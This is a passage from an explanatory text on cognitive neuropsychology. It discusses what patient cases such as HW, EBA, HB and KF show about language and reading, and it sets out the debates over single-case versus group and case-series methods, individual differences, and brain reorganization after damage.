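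HW understood spoken verbs perfectly and could write verbs, so verb meanings were intact, as was anything else that speech and writing share. The damage must therefore have affected a part of the system used only for speech. Damage there could impair verbs more than nouns only if that part handles verbs and nouns differently. SJD's results lead to the same conclusion about writing. Caramazza and Hillis concluded that the spoken and written stores each represent grammatical class.

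This conclusion requires both patients, because with HW's case alone a theorist could say that only the spoken store distinguishes nouns from verbs. It also requires that HW's verb problem come from one functional lesion. A patient with several lesions could have difficulty with words in general for one reason and with spoken verbs for another.

In a later paper, *Representation of Grammatical Categories of Words in the Brain*, Hillis and Caramazza (1995) admitted that the evidence was weakened because both patients were worse with verbs. This pattern could arise without a store organized by grammatical class. Verbs may be harder than nouns, so that any damage to speech or writing affects them first. Or verbs may be more closely connected to the processes that build sentences, so that damage to those connections would mainly affect verbs.

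A third patient, EBA, had the opposite problem in speech. Shown the same pictures as HW, she named 70% of the actions and 10% of the objects. If verbs were harder than nouns for everyone, she should not have done so much better with verbs. Berndt et al. (1997) likewise argue that other patients who produce verbs better than nouns rule out the idea that verbs are just more vulnerable.

EBA could often produce a word as a verb when she could not produce it as a noun. Asked to read the noun *comb*, she said "It's used to comb your hair". In another test, she heard definitions of words such as *shed* and had to supply the word. She gave 12 of 16 when the definition described the verb, but only 3 of the same 16 when it described the noun. Two healthy people of similar age and education did slightly better with the nouns.

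EBA had trouble with nouns when speaking but with verbs when reading. She matched 98% of written nouns to the right pictures but only 43% of written verbs, although she understood both kinds of word perfectly when she heard them. Hillis and Caramazza therefore attributed these problems to two functional lesions, one in recognizing written verbs and the other in retrieving spoken nouns.

They could test this proposal because reading aloud requires both abilities. EBA could not sound out words at all, so she had to recognize a written word and then retrieve its spoken form. The two success rates should multiply:

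- Verbs: 43% recognized × 72% named = 31% read aloud. EBA read 33%.
- Nouns: 98% recognized × 12% named = 12% read aloud. EBA read 9%.

The calculation assumes that the verbs she recognized were no easier to say than the others. But Hillis and Caramazza set both percentages without using her reading scores, so the match is not circular.

Later critics proposed an explanation based on imageability, or how easily a word calls a picture to mind. Verbs are usually less imageable than nouns, and the studies of HW, SJD and EBA had not controlled for this. A weakened connection from meanings to spoken forms might fail first for less imageable words, which would look like a verb deficit in speech alone. That could explain HW, and a similar weakness in writing could explain SJD. It does not explain why EBA was worse at *saying* nouns than verbs. She also recognized abstract and concrete written nouns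 equally well (16 of 21 each). The imageability explanation therefore weakens the evidence from the original pair of cases more than it weakens the combined evidence.

Researchers also disagree over whether the distinction between nouns and verbs must lie in the stores. Some theories include an intermediate level, the lemma, which represents a word and its grammar before the speaker or writer selects a spoken or written form. If lemmas exist, the system could record grammatical class once, and HW could have damage to the connections between verb lemmas and spoken forms. In *How Many Levels of Processing Are There in Lexical Access?*, Caramazza argues that this level is unnecessary because people can go directly from meanings to spoken or written forms that already carry grammatical information. But the level could exist even if it isn't needed to explain patients' errors. The cases are stronger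 evidence that damage can affect nouns and verbs differently in speech and in writing than that the damage is in a store rather than in the connections to it.

Speaking and writing can also be impaired separately at the level of whole sentences. Rice University's press release *How the human brain separates the ability to talk and write* (2015) describes research on stroke patients who could write a grammatical sentence but not say it, and on others with the reverse pattern.

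### HB and MMG and the cause of phonological dyslexia

The two-route theory attributes phonological dyslexia, a selective difficulty reading nonwords, to damage to the non-lexical route. A rival theory attributes it to a more general phonological impairment, a difficulty handling speech sounds that affects reading and every other task that requires them.

The rival theory rests on an association described in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Nickels, Howard and Best, 2012): people with phonological dyslexia typically also fail sound tasks that involve no print, such as splitting a spoken word into its sounds or blending sounds into a word. Crisp and Lambon Ralph (2006) found that patients who scored worse on such tasks also read nonwords worse, and concluded that the phonological impairment was responsible.

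Nickels and colleagues answered with two patients whom Howard and Nickels had studied to learn how sound and meaning support short-term memory. HB and MMG both had very short digit spans and did badly at repeating spoken nonwords and at separating the first sound from a spoken nonword. If phonological impairment necessarily causes phonological dyslexia, both should have read nonwords badly. MMG did, but HB read them with normal accuracy and speed, even though his scores on the sound tasks were as poor as MMG's and those of many people with phonological dyslexia.

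MMG is useful mainly as a comparison with HB. MMG's results fit the rival theory, and without HB they would have been just another example of the association. They also make it harder to dismiss the sound tasks as irrelevant to reading, because MMG has the expected reading problem and fails those tasks in the same way as HB.

Crisp and Lambon Ralph could not have found someone like HB, because they selected patients who had phonological dyslexia or the related deep dyslexia. Nickels and colleagues accept selecting patients this way to describe the disorder. To test its cause, however, researchers would also need to select people with phonological impairments regardless of how well they read.

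HB might have used an unusual strategy to read nonwords. Nickels and colleagues acknowledge this general risk and say that a dissociation must be robust and replicable before it counts against a theory. HB's normal speed is some evidence against such a strategy, since most roundabout strategies take extra time.

A stronger reply is that HB's phonological impairment was in processing the speech he heard, not the speech he produced. Howard and Nickels concluded that people have separate phonological stores for the two. Repeating a spoken nonword requires both stores, but reading a printed one aloud requires only the output store. If HB's functional lesion was on the input side, he could fail the sound tasks and still read normally. A defender could then claim that only damage on the output side causes phonological dyslexia, which HB's case does not refute. But supporters of this narrower claim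 could no longer rely on any sound task that requires listening, and would need a measure of output phonology that does not depend on reading nonwords.

A general phonological impairment does not always cause poor nonword reading, but the two often occur together. Howard and Nickels suggest that the reading problem may instead cause the poor performance on sound tasks. Literate people use spelling to help them with these tasks. Someone who has to remove the first sound from "brisk", for instance, may picture the written word and drop the *b*. A person who can no longer connect letters with sounds loses this help and does worse. This could explain MMG's results but not those of HB, who read nonwords normally and still failed the sound tasks, so people evidently fail these tasks for more than one reason.

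### Three forms of inference

The argument from HB breaks an association. The theory held that everyone with a certain impairment must also have phonological dyslexia, and HB had the impairment without the dyslexia. This refutes the theory as long as the scores are reliable, which is a statistical question, and the tests measure the impairment that the theory is about. The argument does not need to assume universality or transparency, because the theory's claim is about people with brain damage. Even if HB's reading system was unusual before his illness or reorganized after it, he would still be a counterexample.

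KF's case refutes the claim that, in the normal system, information must pass through a single short-term store to reach long-term memory. This inference also depends on the assumptions of transparency and universality, because KF might have learned in an unusual way, either only since his accident or all his life. But it does not require a replacement for the modal model. Researchers can disagree about KF's exact functional lesion, as they do about JB's, and still agree that the modal model is wrong.

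Caramazza and Hillis used HW and SJD to posit a new distinction, which requires the most assumptions. They had to assume universality and transparency to generalize from the patients to normal speakers, and fractionation to expect that damage could affect verbs in one store and spare the rest. They also had to assume that no simpler system would produce the same results. That last assumption is the least safe, because the critics could challenge it by appealing to imageability, without testing any new patients.

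Breaking an association therefore needs the fewest assumptions, if the conclusion is only about patients. To conclude from HB that healthy readers pronounce nonwords without the component he had lost, a researcher must also assume transparency and universality, just as in the argument from KF.

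## The dispute over groups, syndromes and case series

HB's results counted against a theory that rested on a correlation across patients. Researchers had been arguing since Caramazza's 1986 paper about whether data from groups of patients can support such theories. Much of the argument was about his homogeneity condition, which requires all the patients in a group to have the same functional lesion.

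### Syndromes as natural groups

Edgar Zurif, Caramazza's partner in the 1976 theory of Broca's aphasia, defended syndromes. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, denied that only single patients can support conclusions about normal function. They considered the choice between groups and single cases unprofitable, and asked instead how researchers should form abstractions useful to cognitive theory, using agrammatism as their test case. In a 1991 reply, Zurif and other colleagues held that syndromes are natural regularities, in which certain symptoms keep occurring together, and that these regularities can constrain a theory before any theory can explain them.

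Doctors recognized Down syndrome from its outward features almost a century before anyone found the extra chromosome. The features did belong together, and the people who had them shared a cause.

Caramazza and Badecker answered that patients classified together are certain to be alike only in the symptoms used to classify them. In medicine, for example, people with anaemia are pale and tired for many different reasons. Researchers had already found that agrammatic speakers do not all have the same trouble understanding sentences.

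A theory should explain why certain symptoms cluster, and researchers can start from a cluster without contradicting Caramazza's argument. But Zurif can justify averaging across patients only if the cluster has a single cause.

More recently, Silveri (2025) defended syndromes in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*. Unlike strokes, degenerative diseases such as semantic dementia spread along particular brain networks, so patients with the same disease should have similar damage. Silveri infers that when symptoms regularly appear together in such a disease, an accident of anatomy is unlikely to be the reason.

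This is a better reason to expect similar patients than a shared speech symptom, but it does not guarantee that they have the same functional lesion. As Silveri notes, patients with semantic dementia have trouble mainly with words if the left temporal lobe has shrunk more, and mainly with faces if the right one has. One network may also support two components that work independently, and the disease will then impair both.

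### Robertson's objections and McCloskey's question

In a 1991 study of arithmetic, Sokol, McCloskey and colleagues treated "the cognitive neuropsychology approach" as limited to single-case studies. Robertson (1993), in *Cognitive neuropsychology is more than single-case studies*, written with Knight, Rafal and Shimamura, gave three reasons for rejecting this limit:

- Group designs are the best way to study whether the mind has separate modules.
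- Patients' brains may have reorganized, and researchers should test this possibility with several methods and several populations.
- The field benefits from belonging to cognitive neuroscience, where evidence about both brain and mind is relevant.

The first claim is the most direct challenge to Caramazza, and there is a good argument for it. If one patient loses ability A and keeps ability B, the explanation may be some oddity of that person. If twenty people with damage in the same place all show the pattern, twenty separate oddities are unlikely. But this argument works only because each of the twenty shows the pattern individually, so the support comes from the repetition, and averaging the patients' results adds little.

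McCloskey gave a similar answer, also in 1993. He granted that researchers could test every member of a group extensively and analyse the results both individually and together. But he asked what use aggregating the data would be if everyone agreed that the individual patterns had to be examined.

### What a case series can test

Schwartz and Dell, in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology* (2010), quote McCloskey's question and answer that researchers need to analyse patients together to find out which scores rise and fall together. In a case series, researchers give the same tasks to a sample of patients, usually ten or more, who differ in the ability of interest. They keep each patient's scores and study the differences between patients, which researchers treat as noise when they average a group's scores.

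Their main example is picture naming. A patient shown a picture of a cat might say "dog" (a semantic error), "mat" (a formal error, a real word that sounds like the target) or something that is not a word. Some patients make almost only semantic errors, and others produce mostly nonwords. This looks like a double dissociation between choosing a word and putting its sounds together.

Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) compared rates of semantic errors and nonwords with overall naming accuracy in 21 patients. Nonwords were rare in mild cases and most common in the most severe ones. Semantic errors increased with severity up to a point, then decreased. A mildly impaired patient who makes semantic errors and a severely impaired one who makes nonwords may therefore differ only in how much damage they have.

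In a later series of 94 patients, severity did not fully explain the errors, because some people named pictures poorly but made far fewer nonword errors than their severity predicted. Schwartz, Dell and colleagues (2006) explained this with a computer model that first selects a word to fit a meaning and then retrieves its sounds. One number, *s*, sets the strength of the connections between meanings and words, and another, *p*, sets the strength of those between words and sounds. For each patient, the researchers found the values that best reproduced the mix of correct answers and errors. A patient with 78% correct answers, 13% nonwords and a few errors of other kinds gets *s* = 0.027 and *p* = 0.019, which means slightly more damage to the connections between words and sounds.

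With two adjustable numbers per patient, a good fit is not very impressive by itself. A better test used something that the fitting had ignored, the grammatical class of the formal errors. In the model, "mat" for *cat* can arise in two ways:

- The speaker selects the wrong word. Because objects have nouns as names, the error must be a noun.
- The speaker selects *cat* but gets its sounds wrong. The result may be a noun such as "mat", or it may be another kind of word, such as "sat".

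In this model, selecting a similar-sounding wrong word, such as *mat* for *cat*, requires weak connections from meaning (*s*) and strong connections to sound (*p*). Weak connections from meaning make *cat* less likely to be selected, and strong connections to sound let activation flow back from the sounds of *cat* to *mat*. The larger *p* − *s* is, therefore, the more of a patient's formal errors should be nouns. Schwartz and Dell report that the patients showed this trend. No single-patient study could have found it, because one patient has only one value of *p* − *s*.

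Covariation can also count against a model. Nickels and Howard (1995) found that an earlier model by Dell and O'Seaghdha implied a positive correlation between the proportion of a patient's errors that were semantic and the proportion of their sound errors that were real words. As Nickels and colleagues recount, the correlation did not hold. A single patient with many semantic errors and few real-word sound errors could not have shown this, because even a strong correlation allows exceptions.

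### Which patients to include

Case series also have the homogeneity problem. Schwartz and Dell acknowledge that a trend across patients can combine different relationships, just as a group mean can average over patients with different lesions.

According to Nickels and colleagues, patients in a case series must have different scores, because nothing can correlate with a score that is the same for everyone, but the differences should have the same source. If some patients name few pictures because they cannot retrieve words and others because they cannot see the pictures properly, only part of the variation in naming scores is due to word retrieval.

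Researchers therefore have to exclude some people, and the right exclusions can depend on the theory under test. Nickels and colleagues give the example of a study of semantic errors. If information flows only from meaning to sound, damage to sound processing should not cause semantic errors, so it may seem sensible to exclude patients with such damage. But if activation also flows back from sound to meaning, this damage could cause semantic errors, and excluding these patients would remove the evidence that could decide between the two theories.

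Dell and colleagues left out patients who often gave no answer or had trouble articulating. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, point out that most of the patients whom the model predicted badly often gave no answer. They still consider the exclusion reasonable, because the study was about wrong answers and others could examine its limits. That is fair as long as nobody presents the model as an account of naming problems in general.

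Stating the criteria also shows how common a pattern is. Bird and colleagues (2003) wanted to explain why some people with Broca's aphasia produce irregular past tenses (*went*) better than regular ones (*walked*). They screened 50 patients and found this pattern in 10. A study of one of those 10 would not have shown that the other 40 lacked it.

### When a patient does not fit

Schwartz and Dell recommend that researchers look more closely at patients who depart from the trend. In the series of 94, nine people named fewer pictures than normal but made almost only semantic errors, a combination the model does not predict. Further tests showed that some of them had damage to word meanings, which the model assumes are intact. Others fitted badly because of the way the model treated missing answers. Schwartz and Dell accept that the three patients who remained unexplained challenge the theory,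 and possibly its assumption that activation flows back to words as strongly as it flows forward.

Nickels and colleagues object to giving the extra tests only to the patients who deviate. Suppose a researcher finds that an outlier has poor attention and concludes that this explains the odd score. Patients who fit the trend may have equally poor attention, but the researcher will not know without testing them too. The objection applies to Fischer-Baum and Rapp's series of 12 patients who wrongly repeated letters from earlier words when spelling. One man repeated letters much more often than his other errors predicted. Further tests showed that he also repeated earlier responses when naming and copying, and the researchers suggested a general failure of inhibition. That explanation is plausible, but it would be much stronger if the other 11 patients did not also repeat responses in those tasks.

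The two camps disagree more sharply about outliers that nobody can attribute to noise. Nickels and colleagues accept that an outlier can be noise, for example when poor hearing lowers a score on a comprehension test, but insist that a reliable one can refute a theory. Lambon Ralph and colleagues reply that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a few badly predicted patients need not refute a computational model that predicts most of the others well.

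Woollams and colleagues (2007) studied the link between semantic dementia and surface dyslexia in a case series of 51 patients, with 100 observations because some patients were tested more than once. Scores on tests of meaning accounted for half the variation in how accurately the patients read irregular words. Of the five patients who were far from the trend, two read worse than expected and three read better. Those three seemed to read normally at first although they had lost word meanings, but all of them later developed surface dyslexia.

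Woollams and colleagues suggested that, before they became ill, the three had relied less on meaning when reading. A triangle model with this kind of individual difference could reproduce the pattern. But Lambon Ralph and colleagues admitted that they had no evidence about how these people used to read. Coltheart drew the opposite conclusion from the same study, dismissing the correlation as an accident of which brain areas the disease affects.

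Woollams and colleagues counted a patient as an outlier if their score was more than two standard deviations from the trend. If ordinary variation follows a normal distribution, about five in 100 observations will be that far away, so the number of outliers needs no special explanation. But Coltheart's argument does not depend on the number of outliers. If reading irregular words requires knowing their meanings, one person who reliably reads them without that knowledge would refute the theory. The theory can allow for such a person if it claims only that meaning helps, and helps some people more than others. Supporters of the triangle model have moved to this second claim, which is harder to refute until someone can measure how much a person relied on meaning before the illness.

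Lambon Ralph and colleagues make a stronger point about JH, a patient whom Tree and Kay reported in 2006. JH read nonwords badly but did not have the general difficulty with speech sounds that usually accompanies phonological dyslexia, so he was an exception in the opposite direction from HB. He read 58% of nonwords on one standard test, which matched the highest score in Crisp and Lambon Ralph's series of 12 patients, eight of whom scored below 33%. JH's reading problem was mild by comparison, so any accompanying problem with speech sounds might have been too mild to detect. If he had taken all the tests that those 12 patients took, researchers could have checked whether he was really different.

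### Has the method limited the field?

In 2009, Karalyn Patterson and David Plaut argued more broadly that cognitive neuropsychology had little influence on cognitive science because it relied almost entirely on single cases and dissociations, and explained them with shallow box-and-arrow diagrams. They recommended case series, more attention to associations, and explicit computer models.

Coltheart replied in 2010 that the field is concerned only with the functional architecture of the mind, regardless of how the brain implements it. Patterson and Plaut agreed that this described what researchers had been doing, but argued that so much is now known about the brain that ignoring it is unwise and keeps the field isolated.

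Coltheart's reply explains why a cognitive neuropsychologist may ignore the brain, but it does not address the complaint about single cases and dissociations, which would apply even if nobody cared about the brain. But that complaint is too sweeping. The case of KF changed theories of memory, and Coltheart's own two-route theory is an explicit computer model. Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, add that researchers still widely cite and teach the evidence from patients.

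Patterson and Plaut have a stronger case about associations, because damage to a component that serves more than one task should impair all of those tasks. In the two-route model, for example, damage to the store of spellings should impair both lexical decision and the reading of irregular words. Lambon Ralph and colleagues point out that the model correctly predicts this association, although its supporters are better known for collecting dissociations.

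They also describe a worry raised by their colleague Eleanor Saffran, who published many single-case studies herself. In the early years, researchers could mention a patient's initials and everyone knew the case. There are now too many patients for anyone to remember, and different laboratories rarely use the same tests, so two reports that seem to conflict may not. She feared that an endless series of single cases would never build into a body of knowledge. Her colleagues propose a finite number of case series instead. Researchers who study single patients could meet part of her worry by agreeing on a common set of tests. Nickels and colleagues in effect require this when they define a case series as a set of single-case studies with the same tasks and materials.

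### Sixty-four patients chosen by lesion

Researchers usually learn about a patient because the deficit is striking. They rarely publish papers on people with similar damage who have no deficit or a broad one. The published cases therefore show that a pattern can occur, but not how often it does.

In visual recognition, single cases suggested that reading and face recognition are largely independent. Some people lose the ability to read but still recognize faces (pure alexia), while others can read but no longer recognize faces (prosopagnosia). Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, looked for these patterns in patients who had not been selected for having them.

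The researchers recruited 64 people who had had a single stroke in the territory of the posterior cerebral artery, which supplies the underside of the back of the brain (the ventral occipito-temporal cortex). They chose patients by the site of the damage, regardless of which abilities were impaired. The damage was on the left in 32, on the right in 23 and on both sides in nine. The researchers also tested 46 people of similar age without brain damage.

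The patients and control subjects took comparable tests with words, objects and faces. In one test, they saw an item and judged whether the next was the same. Later, without warning, they had to pick out the items they had seen. The researchers combined the results of four tests into a score for each category and compared every patient with the control subjects, allowing for age.

| Categories in which the patient had a deficit | Patients |
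|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| One | 6 |
| Two | 15 |
| All three | 22 |

Six patients had a deficit in only one category, and in all six it was words. In five of them, the gap between words and the other two categories, faces and objects, was also abnormally large, which meets the stricter standard for a dissociation. These five clear cases made up about 8% of the sample, or 12% of the 43 patients with any deficit.

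The title is right that deficits confined to one category were rare, but 34 of the 43 impaired patients had a dissociation between at least two categories. A patient who fails with words and objects but recognizes faces normally is not "category-selective" in this study, yet is still evidence that reading needs something that face recognition does not.

A second analysis supports the same conclusion. Rice and colleagues reduced 22 tests to two underlying dimensions. One covered the word tests and some object tests, and the other covered the face tests and the remaining object tests. Of the 27 patients outside the normal range, 22 were outside it on only one dimension. The method constructs dimensions that are uncorrelated across the patients, which makes such splits more likely. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a single recognition system that fails as a whole.

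The absence of pure face deficits in these patients is weak evidence that such deficits do not exist. Rice and colleagues note that one region critical for recognizing faces lies near the edge of this artery's territory, and that none of their patients had damage confined to that region. Prosopagnosia more often follows other kinds of brain injury. The deficits in word reading also call for caution, because healthy adults read single words so quickly and consistently that a slight slowing counts as abnormal, whereas their scores on face tests vary much more.

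The study undermines conclusions about what is typical. Early reviews of published cases found that word and face deficits were relatively independent, but researchers had often chosen those patients because their deficits were selective. The study does not undermine inferences that need only one reliable patient. Five people who have trouble with words but not with faces or objects are still evidence against the claim that all three depend on exactly the same processes.

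Selection also makes single cases less trustworthy. Someone who looks through hundreds of patients will find a few apparent dissociations by chance. Researchers who recruit a patient for a reading problem also seldom test face recognition as thoroughly as reading. When Behrmann and Plaut (2014) used sensitive tests of both abilities, patients with apparently pure deficits in one also had milder deficits in the other. A dissociation is therefore more convincing if the report says how many patients the researchers considered, and if they tested the spared ability as thoroughly as the impaired one.

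### Fewer single-patient studies

Single-patient studies have become less common. Cubelli and Della Sala, editors of the journal *Cortex*, found that only 10 (7%) of the 137 research reports on human participants in its 2016 issues concerned single cases. They said that submissions of single-case studies were falling sharply, and that several major journals discouraged them or accepted them only in short form. *Cortex* responded with a permanent section for single-case reports, with no word limit.

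Medina and Fischer-Baum argue that the decline has more to do with incentives than with flaws in the method. One patient can require months or years of specially designed experiments, usually for a single publication, and another stroke can end the project early. Young researchers need many papers to get a permanent job, and brain imaging is a faster and more fashionable way to produce them. These reasons are plausible, though both work in the field and have an interest in the answer.

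Recruiting and testing enough patients is still difficult with case series. Schwartz and Dell warn that only a few institutions may be able to do it, and they recommend sharing patients, test materials and data. To that end, a group that included both of them built a searchable online database of how people with aphasia perform on picture naming and other tests.

There has been little sign of a revival since then. Silveri mentions in 2025 that some still consider the single-case approach to be in decline, though she gives no figures. She wants research on patients to take priority over brain imaging, but she expects the most from studies of groups of patients with the same degenerative disease.

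## Individual differences and reorganization after damage

KF's case supports conclusions about normal memory only if his memory was organized like everyone else's before his accident (universality) and the accident did not reorganize it (transparency). Critics have looked for evidence against both assumptions.

### Were patients alike before the damage?

Tim Shallice, who studied KF, has long warned that a patient may have been unusual before the damage. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists such individual differences among the things that can mislead a researcher who studies single patients. According to *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017), Shallice argued in a 2015 review of Caramazza's assumptions that the assumption of universality ignores important differences in functional architecture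 that people had before they fell ill.

Readers may differ in how much they rely on meaning, and Woollams and colleagues used this difference to explain their outliers. If some readers could pronounce *yacht* only through its meaning and others had a direct route, a researcher who studied one patient with semantic dementia could describe that patient correctly and still be wrong about many other people.

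In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg (1995) objected that a patient with a certain pattern proves only that the pattern exists in at least one person. This is important if everyone had thought it impossible, but it does not follow that the same is true of most people, let alone all. Goldberg thinks that researchers generalize from one patient by assuming, usually without saying so, that lesions vary greatly from patient to patient but minds hardly vary before the damage. On these assumptions, clean dissociations are rare because a lesion seldom hits exactly one component. They could also be rare because the people who show them were unusual before the damage.

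Goldberg used himself as an example of uneven abilities before brain damage. He grew up speaking Russian and moved to the United States as a young adult. When tired or drunk, he lost English words for household utensils but kept abstract words, while in Russian he lost scientific terms and mostly kept concrete words. He had never learned many names of flowers and fish in either language. If he had a stroke, a researcher might report several striking dissociations that had existed before it. Goldberg compared general brain damage to a flood over uneven ground, which covers the valleys and leaves the peaks dry.

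Most of this concerns what Goldberg knew and how easily he could retrieve it, and Caramazza and Coltheart's version of universality allows people to differ in these ways. But a researcher could still wrongly infer that a patient's store of flower names is damaged when the patient never learned those names. Comparing the patient with control subjects of the same age and schooling would not reveal the mistake, but asking the patient's relatives might.

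Goldberg also wants researchers to distrust a strong dissociation until they have shown that it is common after damage to a particular brain area, or until other kinds of evidence support it. Asking for other evidence is reasonable, but requiring the pattern to be common is too strict for a theory of functional architecture, because everyone could have two separate components that strokes nearly always damage together.

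Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, illustrate the risk with a mistake in anatomy. In 1564 the surgeon Leonardo Botallo announced that he had discovered a channel in the hearts of calves, pigs, dogs and people. Fetuses have this channel and normally lose it by adulthood. Botallo had seen a few hearts in which it had persisted, and took it for normal adult anatomy.

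After damage to the right side of the brain, many people ignore things on their left, a disorder called neglect. In 1978 Bisiach and Luzzatti described two patients in Milan who left out the left side of the Piazza del Duomo when they described it from memory. From these cases and later group studies, Bisiach and his colleagues concluded that neglect comes from a mental map reduced to one half. But when Bartolomeo and others tested patients with visual neglect in 1994, only about a third also neglected the left side of what they imagined.

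That result corrects a claim about what neglect is, but it is weaker evidence about normal imagery, because the other two-thirds may have had the same architecture and a different functional lesion. Individual differences could also explain the result, since people with vivid imagery may be more likely to develop the imaginal form. Some patients had both forms at first and recovered only from the visual one, so a researcher who tested them only later would have found a dissociation that was absent at the start.

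### Different kinds of mind

Caramazza answers the objection about individual differences by arguing that science does not need everyone to be alike. If there are several kinds of mind, and researchers can tell them apart, universality has to hold only within each kind. This seems right, since nobody thinks that an adult who never learned to read refutes the two-route theory of reading.

The reply works only if researchers can identify the kind of mind by something other than the deficit. Otherwise, they could invent a new kind for every patient who did not fit a theory, and no patient could ever count against it.

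A single case usually can't show whether the patient's cognitive system was unusual before the damage. In Caramazza's argument, performance depends on both the normal system (M) and the lesion (L), so an unusual M with one lesion may produce the same scores as an ordinary M with another. *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology* (2007) argues more broadly against relying on behaviour alone. Different cognitive systems could produce the same behaviour, and research on developmental disorders suggests that a system can look modular when it is not.

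Researchers therefore need evidence about the patient beyond the deficit itself. Bartolomeo and colleagues describe a patient who marked the middle of horizontal lines while awake during brain surgery. When the surgical team temporarily inactivated a tract between the right frontal and parietal lobes, the patient's marks moved far to the right. However, the patient was left-handed, and a scan showed that the right hemisphere handled some language, so the brain might have been unusual in other ways too. Only testing more patients could settle this, and other researchers later obtained the same result in several right-handed patients. The same precaution applies when researchers draw conclusions about the functional architecture rather than the brain.

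Planned surgery for a brain tumour makes it easier than a stroke does to compare a patient's brain before and after damage, because researchers can scan the patient before the operation. Cognitive tests before the operation would be more useful than scans for questions about functional architecture, although a slow-growing tumour may already have changed how the patient's brain works.

Researchers disagree about how much healthy people differ. Price (2018), in *The evolution of cognitive models*, shows scans of two patients with damage to the left angular gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain. One had trouble reading and writing, while the other had a slightly larger lesion but no reading impairment. Price suggests that they may have differed in their earlier experience of reading, in other medical conditions, or in which brain areas did which job. Two people could differ in any of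 these ways and still have the same functional architecture.

*Lost in translation* argues more generally against assuming that a brain network is organized the same way in everyone. If the organization varies, an average is a poor guide to how the network works and to any individual. This would support Caramazza's objection to averages, but it would also make it harder to generalize from one patient.

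*Qualitative Invariant Effects Arise from Neural Constraints* takes the opposite view. It cites an analysis of brain scans from the Human Connectome Project that found a common organization of the pathways between specialized regions. A shared architecture could also explain why a few people show the opposite behavior from most. For example, most healthy people err slightly to the left when they mark the middle of a line. Bartolomeo and colleagues report a study in which three people erred to the right, and in those three the tract that is usually larger on the right was larger on the left. They may have had the same system as everyone else, with a different balance between the hemispheres.

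*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* suggests that healthy people may also choose different ways of doing the same task. Two people who remember a list in different ways may have the same architecture if each could use the other's method. To refute universality, researchers would have to find healthy people with the same language and schooling whose results can be explained only by different architectures, not just by stronger or weaker connections in the same one. The difference would also have to persist when everyone was told to use the same strategy. Even then, Caramazza could defend the single-case method by dividing people into kinds, provided that researchers could recognize those kinds in advance.

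### Four meanings of "reorganization"

Brain imaging of healthy groups also depends on universality. Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that only transparency is specific to research on damaged brains, so evidence against it would weaken cognitive neuropsychology but not the rest of cognitive science. Critics have usually looked for this evidence in the brain's ability to change after injury.

Whether such a change matters depends on what has changed. Reading after damage to the visual word form area is a good test case. This region, on the underside of the left hemisphere, is more active when people read words than when they do other visual tasks.

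| What follows the damage | What this would mean for reading | Does it violate transparency? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a function | Nothing replaces the region's part in recognizing written words | No |
| Use of a backup route | The patient relies on a less efficient right-hemisphere route that healthy readers also have | No |
| Transfer to other tissue | Nearby tissue, or the matching region on the right, starts to do the same job | No |
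| A new process | The patient reads in a way that no healthy reader does | Yes |

Fischer-Baum and Campana count both loss and the use of a backup route as "simple subtraction", because the remaining parts keep the functions they had before. A researcher still has to include the backup route in M, or its errors may look like errors of the main route. For example, Coltheart has proposed that people with deep dyslexia read with the right hemisphere. If so, errors such as reading *daughter* as "sister" are evidence about a normal route, but not about the one that healthy readers mostly use.

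The transfer of a function to different brain tissue after damage doesn't violate the transparency assumption, because the functional architecture doesn't specify where in the brain each component is. If the new tissue performs the function perfectly, the patient has no deficit to study. If it performs the function badly, the researcher will find a weakened component, just as if the original tissue had survived in poor condition.

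Transfer causes much more trouble for locating a function in a healthy brain. A patient who has lost the visual word form area but reads with the matching region in the right hemisphere seems to show that the lost area was not necessary for reading, though it may have been before the stroke.

Transfer of a function to another region may also impair the functions already there. In people who cannot read, the left-hemisphere region that readers use to recognize words responds strongly to faces. As they learn to read, it responds more to words, and some of the response to faces moves to the right hemisphere. Fischer-Baum and Campana suggest that a stroke on the left could push reading into the right hemisphere, where it would interfere with recognizing faces. They call this "zero-sum functional takeover".

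Behrmann and Plaut found that patients with severe reading problems also had slight problems with faces, and that patients with severe face recognition problems also had slight problems with reading. They inferred that both hemispheres normally contribute to both abilities. But the patients would have shown the same pattern if the two abilities were separate before the stroke and the displaced one then competed with the other for the same brain tissue.

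Fischer-Baum and Campana say that transparency still holds when reading crowds out face recognition in this way, because neither ability now depends on a new sort of process. That is true, but the change violates locality, the assumption that undamaged components work as before. The patient's face recognition has become slightly worse although the stroke did not damage it. A researcher who overlooks this will infer that reading and face recognition share a component in healthy people. Repeated testing could help distinguish the two explanations. If the abilities share a component, the problem with faces should appear immediately after the stroke, but if reading has crowded out face recognition, the problem should develop as reading recovers.

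Only the creation of a new process clearly violates the transparency assumption. Under Coltheart's 2001 version, damage can impair or delete the boxes and arrows of the functional architecture but cannot add any.

It is not always obvious whether a patient has developed a new process or is using an existing backup route. Suppose a patient who cannot recognize letters by sight traces each one with a finger and identifies it from the movement. Healthy people can also identify letters this way, so the patient probably had the necessary connection before the damage. If healthy people could do it only after months of practice, it would be much less clear that the patient was using an existing route.

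### What changes in brain activity can show

After damage to the visual word form area, patients who are reading often show more activity than usual in the matching region of the right hemisphere or in tissue next to the lesion. Researchers have taken this as evidence that the brain has reorganized. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that this does not mean the patient's functional architecture has changed. To refute the transparency assumption, researchers would have to show both that the brain had reorganized and that its new organization carried out substantially different cognitive functions.

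The same increase in activity could come from a backup route, from transfer or from a new process, and it may not help the patient. When Naeser and colleagues (2005) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a right-hemisphere area in people with aphasia, the patients became better at naming pictures. This suggests that activity in that area had been interfering with naming.

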